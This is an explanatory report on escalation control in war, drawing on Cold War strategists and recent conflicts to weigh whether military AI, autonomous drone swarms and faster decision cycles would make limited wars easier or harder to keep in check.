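# Would advanced AI make war easier or harder to control?

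## What escalation control means

Escalation control is the ability of states at war to keep the fighting within limits and to end it before it grows. Strategists, mostly American, worked out the theory in the 1950s and 1960s with a war against the Soviet Union in mind. All nine nuclear-armed states are now investing in military AI, according to Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Those governments want quicker, better-informed decisions and weapons that can do more without a human operator. Would such systems, and the much more capable ones that may follow, make a war easier or harder to keep within limits?

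In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed states patrol a strait with armed drones. The drones clash, and within a few minutes a dozen have been shot down. Nobody is sure which side fired first. Neither government wants a wider war, but each wants to win this clash, which means having its own drones over the strait at the end of the week and the other side's gone.

"Control" means two things. The first is a government's control of its own forces, so that drones return when ordered and no captain sinks a ship on his own initiative. The second is control over how far the war goes, which the enemies have to exercise together, even while fighting, because a limit holds only if both sides respect it. A government whose forces obey every order may therefore still find itself in a much bigger war than it wanted.

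Some analysts think "control" is too strong a word. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends "escalation management" instead in *Understanding Escalation* (2025), and calls even that an ambitious goal. This is a fair objection, since control is a matter of degree and never complete. The important question about a technology is therefore whether it increases or reduces the two sides' joint control.

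### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side thinks important. This definition is slightly reworded from *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), an earlier RAND study for the US Air Force. The line is the most important part of the definition. According to the study, the first firebombing of Tokyo, in March 1945, caused more death and damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders in both countries saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. These lines exist in people's minds, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles to hit an air-defence target in western Bosnia simply because the missiles suited the job. NATO had not used them before in that campaign, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders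 saw their use as a major escalation.

Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, but it fairly often fails to achieve what the government wanted. In the First World War, Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction, hoping to cripple the British war economy. Britain held out, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing a rival's line. The standard example is Korea in late 1950. Washington considered the chance that China would step in and dismissed it. United Nations forces under American command drove north towards the Chinese border, and China sent in its army. For decades, historians assumed that the approach to the Yalu, the border river, had provoked Beijing. As Morgan and colleagues note, later work on Chinese records suggests that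 the real line was the 38th parallel, which the troops had crossed well before. The line was hard to identify even in hindsight, which makes the generals' mistake less surprising.

Accidental escalation follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

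The three kinds of escalation call for different remedies. A government can deter deliberate escalation by making it look harmful to the enemy or pointless. Deterrence doesn't work on an enemy who doesn't realise it is crossing a line, so the government also has to explain where its lines are. To prevent accidents, it needs reliable equipment, well-trained crews and clear rules. These remedies can conflict. Forces on high alert to deter an attack have more opportunities for accidents, and a government that tries hard to reassure its enemy may look too timid to fight. A new technology could therefore easily reduce one kind of escalation while increasing another, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who gives a single verdict on AI without specifying the kind.

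### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's river

The best-known model of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its total arsenal. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* places the first use of nuclear weapons in the fourth group ("bizarre crises") and all-out attacks on cities only in the seventh. More than half the rungs involve some nuclear use, so Kahn evidently thought there were many points at which a war could stop after the first bomb.

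In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped to found, Kahn wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war and that none of them is inevitable. He did not mean the ladder as a prediction. He thought that even a nuclear exchange need not escalate out of control, provided that the nuclear powers had reliable means of directing their forces and understood how to respond in a controlled way. Those are demanding conditions, and much of the argument about AI is about whether they would hold.

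Critics have found several problems with the ladder metaphor. RAND points out that the two sides would have to see the same rungs in the same order and agree on which one they were standing on. Climbing also takes effort, whereas wars can grow without anyone intending it. Morgan and colleagues write that "you cannot fall up a ladder" and prefer the image of two parties descending a treacherous mountainside with the worst at the bottom. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on arms control, objected that Kahn relied heavily on rational choice, when people might not act rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. These objections all seem right. The ladder survives because it vividly shows that a war has many possible stopping places, and Prospect magazine reported that strategists returned to it to think about how the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear.

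A small experiment in *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980; first published 1960), bears on why a war would stop at one of those places. Players commanded two opposing forces on a map and could not talk to each other. Each wanted as much ground as possible, but neither wanted a fight. Each drew the line his troops would occupy, and the two sides would avoid a clash only if their lines matched. Of the 22 people who played one commander, 14 drew their line exactly along a river, as did most of those who played the other. The 15 players who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. A road might have served just as well, but the map had several roads and only one river.

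The river worked as a border because each player could expect the other to expect it, even if neither thought it fair. Schelling thought limits in war hold in the same way, at places both enemies can recognise without discussing them. His sample was informal, and filling in a questionnaire is not much like commanding troops under fire, but real wars have shown something similar. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling described the Korean War as "all out" within specific limits. The armies fought as fiercely as those of the world wars, but neither side used nuclear weapons. Kahn thought the line against using nuclear weapons was clearer and easier to define than any other in war.

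The two governments in the strait might settle on "drones only", so that neither attacks a ship with people aboard. That would be a fairly good limit, because both navies can usually tell whether a ship has a crew. "No more than thirty drones" would be a bad one, because the number is arbitrary.

Schelling's other idea was that a government can credibly threaten to do something that *might* start a nuclear war, even though it can't very credibly threaten to start one on purpose, since it would probably be destroying itself. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Morgan and colleagues describe brinkmanship in much the same way. One side deliberately creates a shared risk of disaster, which could happen whether or not either side wants it, and keeps the risk going until the other gives way. So governments sometimes want a little less control than they could have. A technology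 that gave both sides perfect control would remove this kind of threat, and a government that depends on it might not welcome the technology.

### Five conditions for joint control

Together, the theory and the historical cases suggest that enemies need five things to keep a war limited. The list is this report's own, not one that Kahn, Schelling or RAND drew up, and later sections use it as a checklist for what AI would change.

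1. Each side knows roughly what is happening. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in reply, and Congress authorised the president to use force. A government doesn't need to count every drone, but it will answer an attack that it believes in, whether or not there was one.

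2. Its forces obey. This is harder than it sounds, since forces can obey their standing instructions and still do something their leaders never intended. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 American units followed standard procedures that national leaders did not know about, and several of those procedures could have led to accidental escalation.

3. It can signal to the enemy and be believed. Before China entered the Korean War it tried to warn Washington, too subtly as it turned out, and did not realise that the warning had failed. Some true messages are also too dangerous to send. In the 1980s the American political scientist Barry Posen warned that even a non-nuclear war in Europe could leave the Soviet Union exposed to a nuclear first strike, and frightened enough to use its own weapons. Soviet leaders could hardly have announced that weakness themselves.

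4. There is time to decide. In the psychological research that RAND reviewed, people under time pressure usually gathered less information and made poorer decisions, and people under stress offered solutions before they had considered all the options.

5. Both sides prefer stopping to going on. Kahn observed that one aggressive party is enough to make a quarrel, while it usually takes two to make an agreement. The preference can also fade as a war continues. Mounting losses make victory seem more necessary, and risks that once looked forbidding start to look small beside the costs already paid. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), in an account of Kahn's theory, adds that states are particularly likely to keep escalating when they fear for their existence or are losing at the current level of fighting.

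Better machines might plausibly increase or reduce a government's ability to control escalation, which depends on knowledge, obedience, signals and time. But the government must also want to stop. One with excellent information and perfectly obedient forces may conclude that it would win a bigger war, and start one. AI could affect that choice only indirectly, by changing what each side expects to gain or lose by continuing.

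### Nuclear stability, human control and superintelligence

Command and control consists of the people, rules, sensors and links that leaders use to learn what is happening and direct their forces. The part used for nuclear weapons is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

Writers on military AI describe the human role in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so an officer would authorise every shot that a drone fires over the strait. A human on the loop watches and can veto. With the human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the machine is running. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts that the US Defense Department promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions to begin or end the use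 of nuclear weapons. The promise does not cover conventional drones.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a modest chance of attack might grow as each side came to fear what the other feared, even if both were perfectly rational. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is mostly what limits that fear. A country that has it can wait to see whether an alarm is real, but one that lacks it may feel that it must use its weapons or lose them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that confidence in this capability will also govern how recklessly states use AI, because a state that is surer it could retaliate has less reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines. The article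 concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to test this empirically.

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, so claims about how it would affect war are more speculative than claims about drones or targeting software.

Views on these questions fall roughly into three camps. Some people hold that high-technology war tends to escape control because it depends on fragile command networks. Others emphasize speed and delegating decisions to machines, and fear a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate by reacting to one another. A third group thinks AI would make war easier to control.

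## The case that high-technology war escapes control

The argument that advanced technology makes war harder to limit is older than military AI. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, made it about nuclear war in a 1981 paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). The Reagan administration had just announced an $18 billion programme to strengthen American command systems so that Washington could fight a graduated nuclear war. In such a war, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*, the United States would fire one or a few warning shots, wait for a limited reply, and then escalate in proportion. Ball thought this could not work, mainly for technical reasons.

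### Why command networks fail first

Retaliating is much easier than fighting a controlled war. *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (LIN, 1983), which condenses Ball's paper for an early internet mailing list, explains why. A country can retaliate if a few weapons survive and its command network lasts long enough to carry one order. To control a war, its leaders have to learn what the enemy has hit, choose a reply, send orders to particular units at particular times, and negotiate, perhaps for weeks, and most of the network has to keep working throughout.

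Ball argued that the command network needed to control a nuclear war would not survive one. A worldwide network generally needs facilities that are "large, fixed, and soft", which makes them easy to destroy. A transmitter for the long radio waves that reach submarines, for example, needs an antenna too big to put in a bunker. A nuclear explosion at high altitude also produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends damaging currents through cables and electronic equipment. Flying command posts are harder to hit, but Ball gave them only about three days before tired crews, low engine oil and wrecked airfields put them out of action. According to LIN, the Soviet Union could have used just 2% of its warheads to damage the American network too badly for a coordinated, measured response. The IISS already thought leaders would probably lack the information for full control once a war passed 50 to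 100 nuclear explosions, according to *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a 1980 newspaper report.

This makes the network an attractive first target. An attacker who goes after the weapons has to find and destroy nearly all of them, including those on submarines at sea. Attacking the command system can weaken the retaliation even if many of the weapons survive. In the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, the American strategist Paul Bracken recalls that the US Air Force seriously feared nuclear attacks on Washington, the telephone network and the power grid, which would have led to a "ragged" American response. In "Nuclear Decapitation", the American political scientist John Steinbruner wrote about the extreme version, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off while many of their weapons survive.

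Leaders would also need the same network to stop the war. The American terminals of the hot line to Moscow were in the command centres, so an attack on Washington would have cut it when the two governments most needed to talk. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary, saw a similar problem on the Soviet side. He noted in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985) that the Pentagon wanted to be able to end a major war on favourable terms, but that American military leaders also suggested attacking the Soviet leadership. If they had succeeded, there might have been no one left in Moscow who could agree to a ceasefire.

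Fear of losing the network also pushes leaders towards bigger attacks. A president who expects to lose contact with his forces within the hour will be tempted to give them all their orders now. Ball thought leaders would be under enormous pressure to use the system while it lasted, and that this pressure would favour all-out strikes over limited ones.

Ball claimed only that fine control was fragile. He did not claim that one or even a few nuclear explosions would bring down the whole American network, or that the United States would be unable to retaliate. His claim still holds up fairly well. Much of the equipment he described is gone, but long-wave antennas still have to be big and aircraft still have to land. He also thought this fragility was useful, because leaders who knew they could not control a nuclear war would be deterred from starting even a small one.

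### Forces on alert

Cold War analysts had mostly counted weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, complained in Brookings' *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that they had neglected the system that would warn of an attack and coordinate the response. In peacetime, that system's priority is to make sure nobody fires without an order. As tension rises, it must also keep the forces ready to fire promptly once a genuine order arrives, and Carter described how hard it is to do both.

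Preparing to survive an attack also looks a lot like preparing to launch one. In the 1980s, a missile from a Soviet submarine just off the American coast could have reached the president's command aircraft within ten minutes. In a crisis, the United States would therefore have wanted its command aircraft and bombers in the air. Soviet sensors might have detected them, giving Moscow a good reason to disperse its own missiles. American sensors might then have detected that movement. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Bracken argued that forces on alert become tightly coupled in this way, with each side's precautions setting off the other's.

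Coupling also exists inside a single country's forces, where one alarm can trigger others before anyone has checked the cause. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts an example from the Cuban missile crisis, when a false alarm was much more dangerous than on a normal day. A bear got into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off the intruder alarm. Alerts spread to other bases in the region, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the alarm that announced a war sounded by mistake. An officer realised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

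The country with the weaker command network is under the most pressure. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that a state which fears for its command system may feel compelled to protect its arsenal in ways that risk accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. It might plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or it might adopt pre-delegation, giving subordinates or machines advance authority to use weapons if leaders cannot be reached. Pre-delegation makes a strike on the country's leaders less attractive to an enemy, but it also gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war.

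### How conventional fighting threatens nuclear forces

Ball was mainly concerned with wars that had already gone nuclear. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Barry Posen examines how a conventional war might become nuclear without anyone intending it. He treats the pressure to escalate as something that naturally accompanies fighting on land, at sea and in the air.

Ordinary military tasks are enough to create this pressure. An air force that wants to bomb an army must first disable the radars and missiles protecting it, and the enemy may rely on some of those radars to warn it of a nuclear attack. A navy that wants to protect its convoys hunts submarines, some of which may carry nuclear missiles. Commanders can follow their orders exactly and still weaken the enemy's nuclear force every day. The enemy cannot easily tell whether this is a side effect of the conventional campaign or its purpose.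 Posen (1982) argued in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* that unless the leaders of both superpowers recognised these pressures in advance, the pressures could drive them to decisions they did not want to make.

Analysts now discuss much of this as entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, links or bases, so that an attack on one threatens the other. *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (Acton, 2019) traces the word to Steinbruner, who used it in 2000. Steinbruner had noticed that radars vital to Russia's nuclear deterrent would be close to any fighting in Central Europe, where conventional weapons could hit them even in a minor conflict.

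Nuclear and conventional weapons can also be entangled. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that some Chinese nuclear missiles look much like conventional ones, and that China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either kind of warhead. An American pilot might destroy a nuclear missile, thinking it was conventional. Cyber espionage carries a similar risk, because the victim may mistake code that only collects information for code designed to disable its systems.

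China and Russia already worry that the United States could destroy many of their nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then shoot down whatever they fired back, so losses of this kind would especially alarm them. If they feared for their ability to retaliate, they might disperse their missiles or issue nuclear threats, and Russia might even use nuclear weapons first. The United States could mistake the dispersal or the threats for preparations to attack. Acton and colleagues call this crisis instability.

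### One satellite, seen from both sides

Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect launches of nuclear-armed missiles, according to Acton's research, quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. They now also help to trigger defences against conventional missiles, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them in a conventional war. Acton gives the example of such a war in Europe between Russia and the United States. Russia fires non-nuclear missiles at targets there, and American defences shoot most of them down.

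A Russian general sees America's missile-warning satellites as part of its air defences, because more of his missiles would get through without their warning. He could disable one with a laser or another anti-satellite weapon, almost certainly without killing anybody. He has no plan to use nuclear weapons, and he may well regard the attack as milder than bombing an air base.

Suppose Russia disables a satellite that the United States uses to detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. The American president could not be sure whether Russia only wanted its conventional missiles to get through or was about to launch nuclear ones. The best way to tell would be to watch for launches, which would be harder without the satellite. An American general acknowledged in 2014 that losing a single early-warning satellite could leave gaps in coverage. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear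 Posture Review*, wrote that once older systems were retired, the country would depend on just six satellites for early warning and four for communicating with its nuclear forces.

Acton and colleagues call the resulting mistake "misinterpreted warning". A president who guesses correctly that no nuclear attack is coming still has a difficult choice. American strategy includes destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible if a war goes nuclear, to limit the damage at home. Those operations need excellent sensors and communications, partly to find mobile missiles. If Russia is steadily destroying those systems, the president may conclude that he has to act before he loses this option. He might bomb anti-satellite weapons deeper inside Russia than any American strike so far. Russian leaders, who believed they had done something fairly minor, would then have to interpret the American attack.

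The same could happen in reverse. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb them to protect its own satellites. *Entanglement*, published by Russia Matters, includes a Russian assessment of what Moscow would do if it lost its early-warning satellites. It might see the loss as the start of a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at destroying its nuclear weapons before it could use them, and begin the sequence for launching long-range missiles. Under standard procedures, the launch itself would probably wait until ground-based radars confirmed the attack or were destroyed. But an American commander might have destroyed the radars for purely conventional reasons, which would remove this safeguard when Moscow might already suspect a counterforce strike.

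To deter such attacks, the United States warned in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Acton objected that few people would believe it would risk tens of millions of deaths over a satellite. He preferred to put 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites built for other purposes, so that losing a few would matter less. The United States has since begun launching missile-tracking satellites in larger numbers, so his 2018 figures are a poor guide to the future. Having more satellites should reduce both the benefit of attacking one and the panic when one fails, but the president still would not know why Russia had attacked.

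Acton expects the overall problem to get worse, though. Acton (2019) notes in *For Better or for Worse* that early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect launches of long-range hypersonic gliders, which glide to their targets at more than five times the speed of sound. If the United States deployed non-nuclear gliders, Russian early-warning satellites that had played little or no part in conventional war would become worth attacking.

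### What AI-dependent forces add

The same reasoning applies to a force that depends on AI. Suppose each drone in the strait sends its pictures by satellite to a data centre on shore, where software identifies ships and recommends targets. The enemy can then jam the data link, attack the satellite, break into the cloud system or cut the data centre's power instead of shooting down thirty drones. A big data centre fits Ball's description of a command facility quite well, since it cannot move and is hard to hide or protect. It may also serve hospitals and banks, so an attack that one side considers military could look to the other like an attack on its civilians.

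Cutting the link may also make it impossible to call the drones back. In Carter's account, American bomber crews turned back if they received no order to attack. A navy could program its drones to do the same, but the enemy could then defeat them all by jamming the link. A navy that expects jamming therefore has a strong reason to let its drones carry on alone. SIPRI notes that autonomy is especially valuable in electronic warfare, where links between operators and their machines may fail. But if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire that evening, the drones might have no way to receive the order to stop.

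AI can be less centralised than this. Software can run on the drone itself, and a military can keep copies in many places, whereas a president or a radar is hard to duplicate. A well-designed AI network might survive an attack better than the Cold War network that Ball studied. Its survival would help most in controlling a war if it could still carry an order to stop. Designers would have to choose to build in that ability, which costs money and may reduce fighting power.

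AI in conventional forces could also affect nuclear decisions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Many more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but he considered it almost certain that AI would enter the systems around NC3.

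AI errors could reach the president even though nobody has put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. An image-recognition program might mislabel some trucks as missile launchers, and a language model might repeat the error in a summary for an analyst, whose assessment goes into a briefing for the president. The president may not know that AI contributed to it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, which seems like the least they should do.

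These connections make entanglement harder to see. Military planners can know that an early-warning satellite has a nuclear role, but they may not know that a particular data centre processes intelligence for nuclear commanders. If the systems were built piecemeal, the data centre's owners may not know either, and a government that does not realise a target is important cannot warn its enemy against attacking it.

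SIPRI adds that AI may lead both sides to expect conventional attacks to succeed more often. A state might use AI to launch a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The victim's fear could be dangerous even if the AI was much less capable than the victim believed.

### The record of limited wars

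Some analysts think the whole theory is mistaken. Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, say that it rests on the false logic of "use it or lose it". They add that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing inadvertent nuclear war, and that such systems may even strengthen deterrence. The first objection has some force, because a leader who expects to lose some nuclear weapons does not obviously gain by starting a nuclear war, particularly if enough weapons will survive to retaliate later.

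Recent history also seems to support them. India and Pakistan fought over the heights around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the war ended when Pakistani forces withdrew. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Indian strikes reached Nur Khan, an air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and a ceasefire followed within hours.

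The war in Ukraine has lasted much longer and involved far more advanced technology. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds that cyberattacks, satellite intelligence and precise long-range strikes have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Acton worries about attacks on entangled targets like this one, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

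These three wars are good evidence against the view that modern conventional war near nuclear weapons is almost bound to go nuclear, but much weaker evidence against smaller risks. If each war had carried an independent one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, all three would still have had a 73% chance of staying conventional. Three wars therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size, which would still be terrible. Counting Korea and the other limited wars of the Cold War would strengthen the evidence somewhat, but most of them involved far less shared technology.

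The three wars also lacked the conditions that make entanglement most dangerous. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think a Ukrainian attack on a radar was the opening move of a nuclear strike. An American attack on the same radar would have been much more frightening. In Kargil, neither side tried to dismantle the other's command network. May 2025 is the hardest case for the theory, because one nuclear power did strike near the other's nuclear headquarters, but the fighting lasted only four days, which left little time for it to wear down either side's nuclear forces.

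Fear probably helped to keep these wars limited as well. In the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration was seriously worried that Russia would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and it signalled limits on the advanced weapons it would send. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the war in Ukraine may illustrate the "stability-instability paradox", in which both sides fear nuclear war and so feel able to do each other serious harm short of it, while taking care not to start one. Ball expected leaders to avoid a nuclear exchange because they could not control one, so the fact that they have avoided one is little evidence that they could control it.

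Ball's claim remains untested, since no two countries have exchanged nuclear strikes. The record challenges Posen and Acton more strongly, because their warnings concern conventional war. It suggests that governments can keep such a war limited when they are frightened enough to leave important targets alone. But according to Acton and colleagues, China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on entangled targets if they fight each other. Such a war would be very different from any on the record.

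## The case that speed and delegation make it worse

Ball worried that command networks would break in a war. A war might also escape control while the networks still work, if governments have given machines the authority to fight and the machines fight faster than people can follow.

Paul Scharre is probably the best-known analyst making this argument. He led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He often warns of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) traces the phrase to Chinese military academics.

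Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that some naval air and missile defences have had an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once sailors switch it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself, because people would be too slow. Scharre expects this small area of machine combat to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight each other along a whole front. Commanders would be a bit like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to step in during the fighting.

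Scharre fears a "flash war", an accidental war that could escalate within minutes although neither government wanted it. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped cause a sharp fall in American share prices. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, quotes him asking, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt a war on behalf of both sides.

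The Economist reached much the same view in a December 2026 editorial, which the news site Infobae published in Spanish. The Economist accepted that AI and robots might strengthen defenders and so discourage invasions, but found the pessimistic case more convincing. It warned that when two AI-equipped forces meet, the situation could worsen too fast for people to stop it.

Armies are still a long way from this. When Scharre spoke in October 2025, people were still remotely flying most of the tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine, and the drones did not cooperate with each other. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that by November 2026, many drones in that war had AI that took over for the last 500 metres of an attack, which is a real but narrow form of delegation.

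### Less time to decide

AI speeds up the fighting and gives commanders far more information than they can read. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a possible feedback loop in which commanders need AI to make sense of a fast battle, but using it makes the battle faster, so they need it more. Eventually people may be unable to assess the battlefield and may have to leave the decisions to machines.

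The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that a remote operator adds up to a few seconds of communication delay and perhaps a few minutes of thought. People can keep making the decisions only where that delay would not make them lose the fight or the weapons. Commanders had more time in the Cold War. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, which gave people on both sides time to check several nuclear alarms and find that they were false. Altmann and Sauer conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

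Short decision times also favour whoever shoots first. If two swarms are close enough to destroy each other within seconds, a commander who waits for confirmation may have nothing left to fire. The "use it or lose it" argument, which Kroenig and Massa reject for nuclear weapons, is much more convincing for drones. They are cheap and uncrewed, and firing them early doesn't look like national suicide. Altmann and Sauer expect low costs, low casualties and the difficulty of defending against a swarm to create a strong incentive to attack first.

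James Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, extends the argument from commanders to governments in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021). Building on Posen's work, he argues that spirals of action and reaction would unfold much faster in a digital-age war, leaving governments fewer ways to de-escalate and less time to try them. He also expects leaders with too much information, much of it unreliable, to rely more on mental shortcuts.

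Formally keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve this. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, cites reports that people made some AI-assisted targeting decisions in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. A person approved each target, but it is hard to see what they could have checked in that time.

Still, less time to decide doesn't necessarily lead to escalation. An officer under time pressure can decide to hold fire, and software can do so more reliably. Whether fast systems escalate a fight depends on how they respond to each other's moves.

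### Algorithms that first meet in battle

A navy can test its drones against each other and against a simulation of the enemy's drones, but not against the enemy's actual software, which is kept secret. Altmann and Sauer therefore think that nobody could test how two hostile swarms would interact or foresee everything that might result. In their example, the swarms are close together during a severe crisis, and each has to react to signs of an attack within a split second. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, or a simple malfunction could start the shooting.

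In a civilian example, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers were using pricing programs that reacted to each other. Neither program was broken, and each would probably have been harmless if paired with a different program. The problem was the number of price changes made before one of the sellers noticed and stepped in, rather than their speed, since the price took weeks to climb that high.

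A made-up example shows how the number of rounds matters. Suppose each side's system in the strait responds to the other's last act at 1.2 times its strength, and a response comes every 10 seconds. If people need 5 minutes to understand what is happening and intervene, there is time for 30 responses, and the fighting would become about 237 times (1.2³⁰) as intense as when it began. If each system responded at 0.9 times the strength instead, the fighting would have fallen to about 4% of its original intensity by the time people could intervene.

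| Strength of each answer | One exchange a minute (5 exchanges) | One every 10 seconds (30 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the last act | 2.5 times the original intensity | 237 times |
| Equal to the last act | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.9 times the last act | 59% | 4% |

So whether speed escalates a conflict depends on the response rule. Faster responses let a bad rule escalate the conflict further before anyone can stop it, but they also let a good rule calm things down sooner.

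A government might choose a number like 1.2, because both sides in the strait want to win the clash and the obvious way to win is to hit back a little harder. The Economist's editorial raises the concern that bad leaders will tell their systems to put military advantage above everything else, which would amount to setting the number well above one. The number could also arise without anyone choosing it. If both navies program their drones to match the enemy's last attack exactly, and both sets of sensors overestimate attacks by 20%, each response will be 1.2 times as strong as the last, even though both governments would believe they were only keeping pace.

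One cautious side can sometimes stop the escalation alone. If one system responds with 1.2 times the intensity of the other's last action and the other responds with 0.8 times, each pair of responses multiplies the intensity by 0.96. After 30 responses, it has fallen to about 54% of its starting level. But the cautious side has to accept doing worse in each round, and a navy trying to win may not accept that for long.

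The example leaves out a lot, most obviously that real forces run out of weapons. If the clash began with one drone and each navy had thirty to lose, both would run out well before the 5 minutes were up. The losses would be expensive, but this might not be escalation in the sense that matters most, because the fighting would have stayed within "drones only". The situation is dangerous if the software is also allowed to use other weapons, or attack other kinds of target, when the drones are gone. In that case, a limit on what the machines may attack would matter more than a limit on how fast they may attack.

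### Error or intent

Suppose one of the drones fires on a patrol boat and kills six sailors, breaking the "drones only" limit. The drone may have misidentified the boat as uncrewed. The navy may have loosened the software's rules the night before without telling the foreign ministry. Or the government may have decided to escalate. All three would look the same from the other side of the strait.

The government could blame a malfunction, but a government that had acted on purpose would say the same. Human forces also create this doubt, since a captain can disobey orders. But a government can relieve the captain of command and try him in public, which is a hard step to take and therefore fairly believable. Altmann and Sauer note, in a discussion of legal responsibility, that nobody can court-martial a machine. To prove that the software had failed, the government might have to show its enemy,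 during a war, the code that runs its weapons.

Each side's beliefs about the other's technology can make this worse. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often using outdated or inaccurate figures. An official who thinks the enemy's software is superb will find it harder to believe that it shot the wrong boat by accident. Johnson also warns that a state may mistake a rival's angry response for unprovoked aggression because it doesn't realise that its own actions provoked the rival. If its software caused the provocation, the state's leaders may first learn of it from the enemy.

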